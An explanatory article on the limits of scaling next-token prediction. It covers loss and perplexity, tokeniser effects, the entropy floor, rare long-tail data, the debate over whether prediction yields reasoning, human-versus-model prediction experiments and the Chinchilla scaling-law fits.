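# The limits of scaling next-token prediction: rare data, the remaining loss and general reasoning

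## Next-token prediction, its loss and the gap that remains

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Developers first train the network on a single task, predicting the next small piece of a very large body of text, and track its average error, called the loss. The loss has fallen steadily as models and training texts have grown. It is less clear whether further growth will remove the remaining error, because much of what people write about comes up seldom, and a model can do well on common cases in ways that don't help with rare ones. People also disagree about whether a system that learned only to predict would thereby learn to reason.

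### Tokens and training

Tokens are small pieces of text, either words or parts of words. A program called a tokeniser, which developers fix before training starts, cuts text into tokens from a set list, the vocabulary. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) report in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and that a token covers 4.79 characters on average in ordinary web text. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take several.

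Training starts with random weights and repeats a short cycle, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes. The network receives a stretch of real text and returns, at each position, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. The training software computes the loss from the probability the model gave the true token, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It then moves on to the next stretch of text. Meta ran this cycle on up to 9 trillion tokens for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model by current standards.

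### Computing the loss

Take the sentence "She put the kettle on", and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Text so far | True next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | put | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| She put | the | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| She put the | kettle | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| She put the kettle | on | 0.90 | 0.105 |

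The last column adds up to about 9.54. Dividing by the four predicted tokens gives a loss of 2.38 nats per token, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In general:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N predicted tokens, of ln p(true token | the tokens before it)

The same quantity is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add. The total of 9.54 is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rest of the sentence as a whole. With logarithms to base 2, the total is in bits and equals the length of the shortest code that could store the text with the model's help. This is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training a predictor is equivalent to training a compressor.

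Because the loss is logarithmic, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising the probability of a true token from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the loss on that token by less than 0.1 nats, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 reduces it by 2.3. If a model gives a true token zero probability, the loss is infinite. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

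Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which undoes the logarithm. For the kettle sentence it is about 10.9. A model that gave every true token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor of perfectly predictable text would have a perplexity of 1. People often read perplexity as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. That is a fair way to think about the average, but in the example the model is very uncertain about "kettle" and hardly uncertain at all about "on".

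### Why two losses may not be comparable

Suppose a different tokeniser cuts "kettle" into "ket" and "tle", and a second model gives them probabilities of 0.0125 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the second model has predicted the sentence exactly as well as the first. But the same total of 9.54 nats is now averaged over five tokens instead of four, so the loss per token drops to 1.91 and the perplexity falls from 10.9 to 6.7.

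The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text and not to the tokeniser. Computers store English text at one byte per character, near enough, and bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

The 9.54 nats equal 13.8 bits. The four predicted words and the spaces before them take up 18 bytes, which gives 0.76 bits per byte for both models. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) justifies the conversion on the grounds that a text holds the same amount of information however it is segmented.

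Bits per byte is a much better measure than loss per token, but it still isn't quite neutral between tokenisers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that spread probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, which gives a loss of ln V per token. A larger vocabulary raises that loss and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the untrained model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. With two published tokenisers that each had a vocabulary of 200,000, untrained models differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The paper also examines 85 trained models, alike in layers and training documents but with different tokenisers. On each of four benchmarks, bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their scores. This is a reason to distrust small differences in bits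 per byte between models with different tokenisers, but not to ignore large ones, since the models studied were otherwise so similar.

The choice of text matters at least as much. Scheibner and colleagues ran one model over web pages, Wikipedia and poems, and its loss per character was significantly higher on the poems. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 separate domains of English and code because a model that scores well on one kind of text may not score well on another. A model also predicts better when it has a whole chapter to go on than when it has a single line. All this applies to the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's caution that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each laboratory used its own data and units.

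### The entropy floor and the loss gap

No predictor can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, in a log of fair coin tosses, the best possible predictor gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on every toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats on heads and 2.30 on tails, which averages 1.20. The coin's randomness accounts for 0.69 of that average, and the model could eliminate the other 0.51 by learning the correct probabilities.

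The same split holds for any text:

expected loss = entropy of the text + the model's waste

The entropy floor is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The loss gap is the model's loss minus the floor, and it is the only part that better prediction could remove. (Statisticians call the waste the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.)

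The floor on the loss is known for a coin but not for English, because nobody has the true probabilities of English text. In the middle of the last century, Claude Shannon estimated it by having people guess the next character of a text, and the results suggested to him that extra context stopped helping after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues ran the same test with language models, whose average loss is an upper bound on the entropy. On web text, that loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context. Direct measurement therefore shows only that the floor is below the best loss so far. Any more precise estimate comes from extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte, compared with 0.638 for the best open model it used as a reference.

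It is not always obvious whether an error belongs to the floor or the gap. Errors in predicting tomorrow's coin toss belong to the floor. A stranger's birthday looks just as arbitrary, but accurate texts that mention it always give the same date. A perfect predictor would therefore get it right, so a model's failure counts towards the gap.

### Memorising a birthday, adding two numbers

Birthdays are the clearest example of what a model has to memorise, which here means getting a case right only because that case was in the training data. If an invented beekeeper named Maren Holt has a birthday on 14 March, a model can't work out that date from the name, the job or how calendars work. A model that hasn't learned the date can do no better than give each day of the year equal probability, for a loss of about 5.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 365) if the date counts as one prediction.

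Addition is different. The sum 48,217 + 36,905 = 85,122 may never have appeared in any document, and a schoolchild can still get it by adding columns and carrying. General reasoning means solving problems by steps that also work on cases unlike those in the training data. Could a model memorise its way through arithmetic instead? For small numbers, certainly, and "2 + 2 = 4" must appear in any large corpus an enormous number of times. But there are 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, so a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could not contain most of the sums even if it contained nothing else. A model that reliably gets such sums right has picked up some procedure. (Addition is a narrow procedure, of course. Having it is a long way from being able to reason about anything.)

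The loss does not distinguish between these two routes to a right answer. Training loss can keep falling while a model only stores its examples, so developers also measure loss on held-out text, meaning documents they kept out of training. This stops memorised documents from lowering the measured loss, but held-out text can still repeat facts that appeared in training. If a held-out obituary gives a birthday that was also in a training document, a model that stored the date gets a lower loss.

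### The arithmetic of rare situations

The overall loss is the average loss on each kind of token, weighted by that kind's share of all tokens and added up. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) writes it this way for individual vocabulary items, and the same calculation works for tokens grouped by kind of situation.

Suppose one token in a million comes from a particular kind of situation, and the model's loss on each of those tokens is 3 nats higher than it needs to be. This is a serious failure, because the model typically gives the correct token about a twentieth of its true probability. Removing this excess loss would lower the average loss by 3 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.000003 nats. The table repeats this calculation for other frequencies, with the same excess of 3 nats and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

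| Share of all tokens | Fall in average loss if mastered (nats) | Such tokens in the corpus | Kinds needed to make up 0.03 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.003 | 15 billion | 10 |
| One in a million | 0.000003 | 15 million | 10,000 |
| One in a billion | 0.000000003 | 15,000 | 10 million |
| One in a trillion | 0.000000000003 | 15 | 10 billion |

The last column shows why rare situations, together called the long tail, matter. Each is negligible, but if there are enough of them, they make up a sizeable share of the text and of the gap.

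If a situation covers one token in a million, an extra loss of 3 nats on those tokens raises the average by only three millionths of a nat, which no one would notice on a loss curve. The training signal is diluted too, because each update adjusts the weights to suit a whole batch of text, and a batch of 4 million tokens would contain about four of the relevant ones. As this would suggest, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* describes models learning common short sequences early and refining their predictions of rare ones gradually. Still, 15 trillion training tokens would include 15 million examples, so a larger network or longer training might well fix the weakness. A developer who suspects it can also collect a thousand such cases and test them separately, where an extra loss of 3 nats would be obvious.

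The problem is different for data that makes up one token in a trillion, because the entire corpus contains only about 15 examples of it. A larger network does not add examples, and raising the number to 150 would take ten times as much text of the same mix. How much this hurts depends on what the examples are. If all 15 state the same person's birthday, each gives the model another chance to store that fact. But when the tokens come from 15 unusual legal disputes, each with its own facts, merely storing them helps little with the next dispute. To do well there, the model has to apply what it learned from more common situations, so its performance on rare data depends on its ability to reason.

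### Base models and what comes after

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the next-token stage, and the base model it produces. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training then shapes the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and software rewards the good ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. On either account, a finished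 chatbot's skill at a hard problem is not by itself evidence of what next-token prediction taught, and a base model may have learned something useful even if it answers clumsily.

Two questions remain. The first is whether scale and memorisation can close the loss gap, given how much of the text is rare. The second is whether closing it would require general reasoning, or produce it. Answering one doesn't necessarily answer the other. With enough text and storage, a model might close much of the gap by memorising facts. A model might also learn a fully general method of addition and barely reduce its loss, because sums make up so little of what people write.

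## The argument that good enough prediction requires reasoning

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Trained only to predict the next token, it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic. Gwern Branwen proposed a possible explanation, the "pretraining thesis", in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). When people write, they rely on logic, cause and effect, and memory of what has already happened, and their text carries traces of all three. On this view, a model learns the easy patterns first, and the errors that remain are ones that only understanding can reduce, so a model with a low enough loss must have learned to reason.

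### From letter frequencies to the last bits

Branwen describes training as a descent through levels of loss, measured in bits per character. The numbers are rough and come from watching small models train.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, spelling, punctuation |
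| Below 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Sentences that make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Branwen's figure for human performance |

Errors towards the bottom of the table hardly affect the average loss, even though any reader would notice them. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that picks between "he" and "she" at random has a loss of one bit on that choice, which is 0.014 bits per character when averaged over the sentence's 73 characters. Writing about a dead character as if they were alive, ten sentences after the death, adds far less to the average. This is why Branwen calls the last bits of loss the "deepest".

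Critics of AI often say that only general reasoning can deal with the long tail of rare cases. Branwen uses this claim to argue for scaling, since if the critics are right, a model that does deal with those cases must have learned to reason. The inference is valid, but a falling average loss doesn't show that a model is dealing with rare cases, because it may be improving only on common ones.

Branwen argues that training leads a network to reason rather than store more examples because a general method eventually takes up less space. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so early in training it stores sums. As it sees more different sums, storing them eventually takes more space than the method would, and the method becomes the more efficient way to predict the text.

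This argument only works where there are so many examples that memorising them would take up much of the model's capacity. Branwen grants that a model can learn very common problems one at a time, and that it may see too few instances of rare problems to do better than memorise them. General methods come from the problems in between, which are similar but not identical. So on Branwen's own account, a model does not learn to reason from the rare cases.

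Branwen had other doubts about the thesis, and compared it to a magic trick. Some algorithms can solve every problem in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe, and next-token prediction might have been just as impractical. The signal for logical reasoning is so faint amid the noise that learning from it might take more text than exists. Or a model might use up all its capacity absorbing facts. GPT-3 persuaded Branwen because it seemed to work.

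### Nostalgebraist's four steps

A pseudonymous blogger who had run a language-model bot through several generations of models was less persuaded. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' argument into four steps. (The post dates from July 2021. It came out that November as an unfinished draft, with a warning that its author no longer stood by all of it.)

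1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data, without any new ideas.
2. It could fall all the way to the entropy of the text.
3. A model that had captured every pattern in the text would have a large share of all human abilities. For example, it could write a textbook on an obscure branch of mathematics, or both sides of a debate between leading economists.
4. Loss falls far enough, at a feasible cost, to make models smarter at a rate that matters.

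Nostalgebraist accepted the first three. The first has held up well. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, though we can't tell from this how much of the fall came from scale alone. The second was only a possibility. The formula that Branwen used for GPT-3 has no floor, so it predicts that the loss would eventually reach zero. The Chinchilla fit of 2022 includes a floor, but that floor is an estimate from a curve.

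Steps two and three don't establish how many resources it would take to reach general reasoning. Somebody will build a noticeably smarter model if it takes ten times the resources, but nobody will if it takes 10^100 times. Nostalgebraist also described a worse case, in which most of the abilities people care about appear only when loss is very close to the entropy of text. Loss could then fall for decades, exactly as predicted, without models gaining those abilities.

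Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 10,000 requires reasoning to predict well, and that a model with no ability to reason has a loss 2 nats above the minimum on each of those tokens. This adds 0.0002 nats to its average loss. If a model's average loss is less than 0.0002 nats above the minimum, it must be doing some reasoning. But if the gap is 0.1 nats, we can't tell from the loss alone whether the model reasons, and it could reduce the gap to 0.01 nats by learning more names, dates and turns of phrase.

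Even if perfect prediction requires reasoning, it doesn't follow that a model will learn to reason as its predictions improve. A model may well learn to reason long before its predictions are perfect, if reasoning also helps with common text or takes less space than storing the answers. Whether this happens depends on how training goes, so we can only check by examining trained models.

The last small reduction in loss would also be hard to detect on a loss curve. If the per-token difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and the tokens are independent, the average difference over N tokens has a standard error of 0.5/√N. Reducing this error to 0.000001 nats would take 250 billion tokens of held-out text.

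Nostalgebraist's notes for an unwritten part of the post mention one way the sliver might arise, which Sharma and Kaplan suggested in 2020. The data might vary a lot in some directions and only slightly in others, like the shape of a pancake. A model could master the large variations long before it had the capacity to learn anything about the small ones.

### Was GPT-3 smarter than GPT-2?

In 2021 the case for step four rested on GPT-3 being smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought the evidence for this was poor. OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-3 by showing it 10 to 100 solved examples and then asking for one more answer. A larger model might do better on such a test because it is better at the task, or because it is better at guessing which task is intended. Another blogger's experiments suggested that when GPT-3 translated from French, the examples mainly helped it recognize that the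 task was translation. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task.

The comparison with BERT-Large is less damaging than it looks, because the extra training may have added knowledge that the smaller model lacked. Still, asking for better tests was reasonable.

Branwen argued from the size of the drop in loss, which seemed to be about half, from about 3.3 to 1.73. Much of that apparent drop comes from mixing units. The 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits per token (the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10), while the formula behind the 1.73 gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was about a quarter. The two figures also come from different test texts. If anything, the correction supports step four, because the same new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss.

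Nostalgebraist also theorized that scaling improves a model's weakest areas first, because the loss penalizes very poor predictions most. On this view, a growing model gets slightly better at everything, without sudden leaps in understanding. This is in slight tension with the last-sliver scenario, because a model that keeps improving where it is weakest should make some early progress on reasoning. Both can be true if the text that needs reasoning is rare enough.

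To its credit, the post makes forecasts, but some of them failed. Nostalgebraist expected larger models to be useful but banal, no smarter in kind than GPT-2, and weak at abstract reasoning, adding that "little will come of it". *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's essay, reports that an OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The forecast about abstract reasoning was therefore wrong.

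By the time the post came out, there was already evidence against the claim that abilities almost never arrive suddenly. Nostalgebraist added a note that early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, included tasks where performance jumped at around 100 billion weights. Another forecast, that GPT-4 would still sometimes kill off Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter books, and then bring him back, was much safer because a single lapse would confirm it.

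These failures are evidence against the last-sliver scenario, at least for mathematics. OpenAI expects the loss to keep falling to between 0.68 and 0.70, so whatever made the mathematical results possible was in place before the loss reached that range. The results don't quite establish step four, because OpenAI's finished models were also trained with reinforcement learning.

### What a perfect predictor would know

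Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known spoken case for prediction in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. He argued that because text comes from people with thoughts, feelings and ideas, a good enough predictor would infer these. He also denied that such a model could at best match the people it learned from. If asked what a person of exceptional insight would do, it might extrapolate how that person would behave, even if no such person had ever existed.

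Perfect prediction would not require complete knowledge of the world, because the target is the text that people write, which depends only partly on what is true. After "5 + 4 =", the most likely token is "9", which is also the correct answer. After "The cure for motor neurone disease is", the most likely continuation is a statement that there isn't one, or a quack remedy. Even a model that could in some sense work out a cure would be predicting badly if it gave one. Dating the page to 2060 wouldn't help much, since the people who write such pages today are mostly writing fiction. Nostalgebraist claims that much of language modelling consists of working out which mistakes the writer is likely to make.

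Some questions also can't be settled by reading alone. If two explanations of a disease fit everything written about it, a perfect predictor divides its probability between them, and someone would have to do an experiment to distinguish them.

Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a teacher multiplies the primes 1,009 and 2,003 and prints the product, 2,021,027, followed by the two factors. The teacher only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorise the product to predict the factors. The limit of prediction is therefore whatever the text and its context determine, which is far less than omniscience but may be more than the writers could have worked out themselves.

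Most of step three still holds. A perfect predictor of human text would need to do a lot of reasoning, but it would show that reasoning only where a human writer would have, and it would imitate bad reasoning just as faithfully. Getting useful answers from it is a separate problem. This is consistent with Pachocki's description of the other methods of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

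By November 2025 Sutskever had become more doubtful about scale. In a second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that pretraining data would run out. Sutskever also said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the models' data knows much less but knows it more deeply. These doubts again concern step four, whether more of the same training will produce a good enough predictor. They don't contradict the claim that such a predictor must understand the world.

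### Whether the thesis is testable

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that held-out loss follows a power law, falling in proportion to computing power raised to a small negative exponent. With the exponent of −0.048 that Branwen used for GPT-3, doubling the computing power cuts the loss by about 3%. If the curve flattened, the weak hypothesis would be false. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute this, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If an ability fails to appear, supporters can always say that it may appear in the next model.

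Branwen's essay is open to this criticism. It asks what larger models would learn, and answers "I don't know".

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also warn, citing Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), that an ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how it is scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the tester counts only fully correct answers. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 59%, so steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump in ability.

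Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question what the tests measure. We can learn something general about a person from an IQ test because people who do well on one kind of reasoning problem tend to do well on others. They think nobody has shown the same for language models, so we may learn less from a model's high score than from a person's.

The criticism is fair to the strong hypothesis as they define it, which includes unpredictability, but other versions may still be testable. Nostalgebraist named a specific ability, abstract reasoning, and turned out to be wrong about it. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI forecasts that further "transformative capabilities" will come at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast specifies the loss but not the ability, so it is only partly testable. A fully testable forecast would also specify a set of unseen problems and the share of them that the model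 should solve.

### How well people predict text

The pretraining thesis needs an estimate of how low the loss must go, and Branwen used human performance as the standard. Branwen asked how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it predicted text as well as a person does, at about 0.7 bits per character.

The figure of 0.7 bits per character is uncertain. Claude Shannon's guessing game gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3. Branwen rounded down from that and from later estimates, arguing that such studies use narrow kinds of text and give people little practice. Others objected that with so much uncertainty, GPT-3 might already predict text better than people, and a rough conversion supports this objection. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits per token, or 0.62 bits per character at about four characters per token. Yet nostalgebraist found GPT-3 writing a plot summary in which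 Dumbledore dies and then turns up in the hospital wing.

Another figure in circulation, a human perplexity of 12 per word, suggested that people were far better than GPT-3 at predicting text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced it to a study whose participants rated how human sentences sounded and didn't predict any words. The researchers had extrapolated the figure from the ratings of much weaker models.

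Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on the same task as the models. In their first experiment, 60 people guessed each next token in passages of web text, and the website showed them the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million weights, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. The gap between people and models was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words, perhaps because people find word fragments awkward or because excluding fragments removed many rare names.

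Guessing the likeliest token isn't quite what models train on, so the second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. If a person's probabilities for all tokens add up to 1, then

probability of the true token = 1 ÷ (the sum, over all tokens, of how likely each is relative to the true one)

If there are only three possible tokens, for instance, and a person rates one of the others twice as likely as the true token and the other just as likely, the true token's probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1), or 0.25. Shlegeris and colleagues avoided asking about every token by drawing the alternatives from a small version of GPT-2 and reweighting the answers to account for this. The 54 participants had a higher estimated perplexity than the small GPT-2.

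This second result is much less solid than the first. It covers only 120 passages, and some players found the scoring hard to follow. People are also bad at giving calibrated probabilities, which the method penalizes heavily. The first experiment avoids these problems with probabilities and supports the same conclusion.

A network with 125 million weights probably doesn't reason better than an adult, even if it predicts text better. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, using clues unrelated to whether the text makes sense. Broad knowledge also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the same point and adds that a model can predict better than people and still plan poorly.

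A human-level loss is therefore weak evidence of human-level reasoning, because a model can make up for poor reasoning with a better knowledge of names and word frequencies. A more useful comparison would include only tokens whose prediction depends on reasoning, such as the result at the end of a worked calculation. Shlegeris and colleagues noted that some people still did better than language models on MATH, a set of mathematical problems, even though the smallest model in their first experiment had beaten every player at predicting web text.

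## The Chinchilla fit: the size of the gap and the text needed to close it

Estimates of the loss gap usually come from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models and then extend to models that don't exist yet. The best-known one comes from DeepMind, which used it in 2022 to design a language model called Chinchilla. It divides a model's loss into three parts: the floor, the loss due to the model's limited size, and the loss due to limited text. It therefore also predicts how much more text a developer would need to close the gap.

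### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformer language models with 768 to 1.5 billion weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. When only size limited a model's performance, its loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights, so doubling the size cut the loss by about 5%. When only the amount of text limited it, the exponent was −0.095, and doubling the text cut the loss by about 6%. Neither formula includes a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves would have to flatten before they reached zero, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

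Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with roughly 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor. The term A/N^α is the loss due to limited size, which would remain if a model with N weights had unlimited text. The term B/D^β is the further loss from training on only D tokens, once each. The exponents α and β determine how fast the two terms shrink. (Why they should shrink as power laws at all is another matter, and memorisation alone can produce such a curve.)

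The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

- limited size: 406.4 ÷ (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083
- limited text: 410.7 ÷ (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token

The gap is therefore about 0.25 nats, and two thirds of it comes from limited text.

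The same arithmetic explains why DeepMind built Chinchilla. Its earlier model Gopher took about the same computing power to train, but had 280 billion weights and only 300 billion training tokens. For Gopher, the formula gives a size term of 0.052 and a text term of 0.251. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller network adds 0.03 nats to the predicted loss, but its extra text removes 0.09. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of actual tests. Developers had been following Kaplan and colleagues, whose results implied that with ten times the computing power, they should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion.

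### The refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, working out each run's loss from the colour of its dot. When they fitted the same formula to these runs, they got noticeably different constants.

| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
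| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 406.4/N^0.34 | 482.0/N^0.3478 |
| Text term | 410.7/D^0.28 | 2,085.4/D^0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's gap | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| – from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| – from limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Text needed to halve the text term | 11.9 times as much | 6.7 times as much |

The original fit went wrong because the fitting program averaged its errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding made things worse, because shortening the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical training run. With all the unrounded constants, Chinchilla's gap is 0.23 nats.

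The refit deserves more trust than the published constants. It is closer to the measured loss for 90% of the recovered runs. It also implies that a developer should use about 20 tokens per weight, while the published constants imply about 70. The lower figure agrees with two other methods in the Chinchilla paper and with how DeepMind trained the model.

The last row of the table follows from the exponents. To halve B/D^β, D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 11.9 for an exponent of 0.28 and 6.7 for 0.3658. Chinchilla would need about 17 trillion tokens under the published fit, or 9 trillion under the refit. Each further halving multiplies D by the same factor. Reducing the text term to 0.01 nats would take about 30,000 trillion tokens under the published fit and about 350 trillion under the refit. The first estimate is more than 80 times the second, although both fits describe the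 same experiments.

### Is the floor the entropy of text?

Both fits estimate the floor by extrapolation. Within the range of the experiments, the two formulas nearly agree. For a model with 10 billion weights and 200 billion training tokens, the unrounded published constants give a loss of 2.11 and the refit gives 2.13. The floors differ by five times as much, because a high floor with quickly shrinking terms gives nearly the same loss as a low floor with slowly shrinking terms until the models get very large. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their floor at 0.03 nats, which is already a fifth of the whole gap. That standard error is valid only if the formula is correct.

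The Chinchilla formula may not stay correct far outside the measured range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula by fitting it to small runs and predicting the results of larger ones, using up to 50 times as much computing power as the largest run in the fit. The predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew. Chinchilla itself is outside the range of the original fit, with more than four times as many weights as the largest model included, and the floor is a further extrapolation, to infinite size and text.

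Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text. Their definition lets the perfect predictor see only a limited stretch of preceding text, so a predictor with a longer memory might do better. More seriously, the fit assigns to E any loss that didn't shrink noticeably in the experiments. For example, no run had many more than 500 billion tokens, so most situations that each account for one token in a trillion never came up in training, and the loss on them would have looked constant. E may therefore include some loss that better prediction could remove, unless the power law happens to continue smoothly through the rare cases.

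A newer experiment shows that a fitted limit can be a limit of the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of increasing size on the same 200 million tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve towards 3.43, which suggested that no model could get below that with so little text. They then trained several 300-million-weight models separately and averaged their predictions, and three models were enough to bring the loss below 3.43. The fitted limit for a very large number of them was 3.34, or 3.27 with better settings. These limits are for a fixed amount of text, so they aren't estimates of the entropy floor, but researchers estimate that floor by the same kind of extrapolation.

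Other estimates of the floor vary enormously:

- *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used web text from a collection called C4, and its constants imply a floor of 1.87.
- Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, got 2.37 on educational web pages. They warn that their six runs are barely enough to determine the constants.
- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got 0.31 on filtered web text with a different formula.

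Differences in text and tokeniser must explain some of this variation, but they can hardly explain a range from 0.31 to 2.37. A perfect predictor would typically give the true token a probability of 74% if the floor were 0.31, and 16% if it were 1.82.

The Chinchilla formula adds the size and text terms, so extra text reduces the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. Xu and colleagues trained 20 combinations of model size and text, with repeated passes over the text, and found that extra text helped larger models more. If that also holds for ordinary training, we can't cleanly attribute two thirds of a gap to limited text.

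The refit's 1.82 is probably best read as the loss that this kind of model, with this kind of training, seems to be approaching. The entropy of the text may well be lower, in which case the true gap is larger than 0.16. (The recent OpenAI loss of about 0.76 doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from different text and perhaps different units.)

### How long it takes to spot the model

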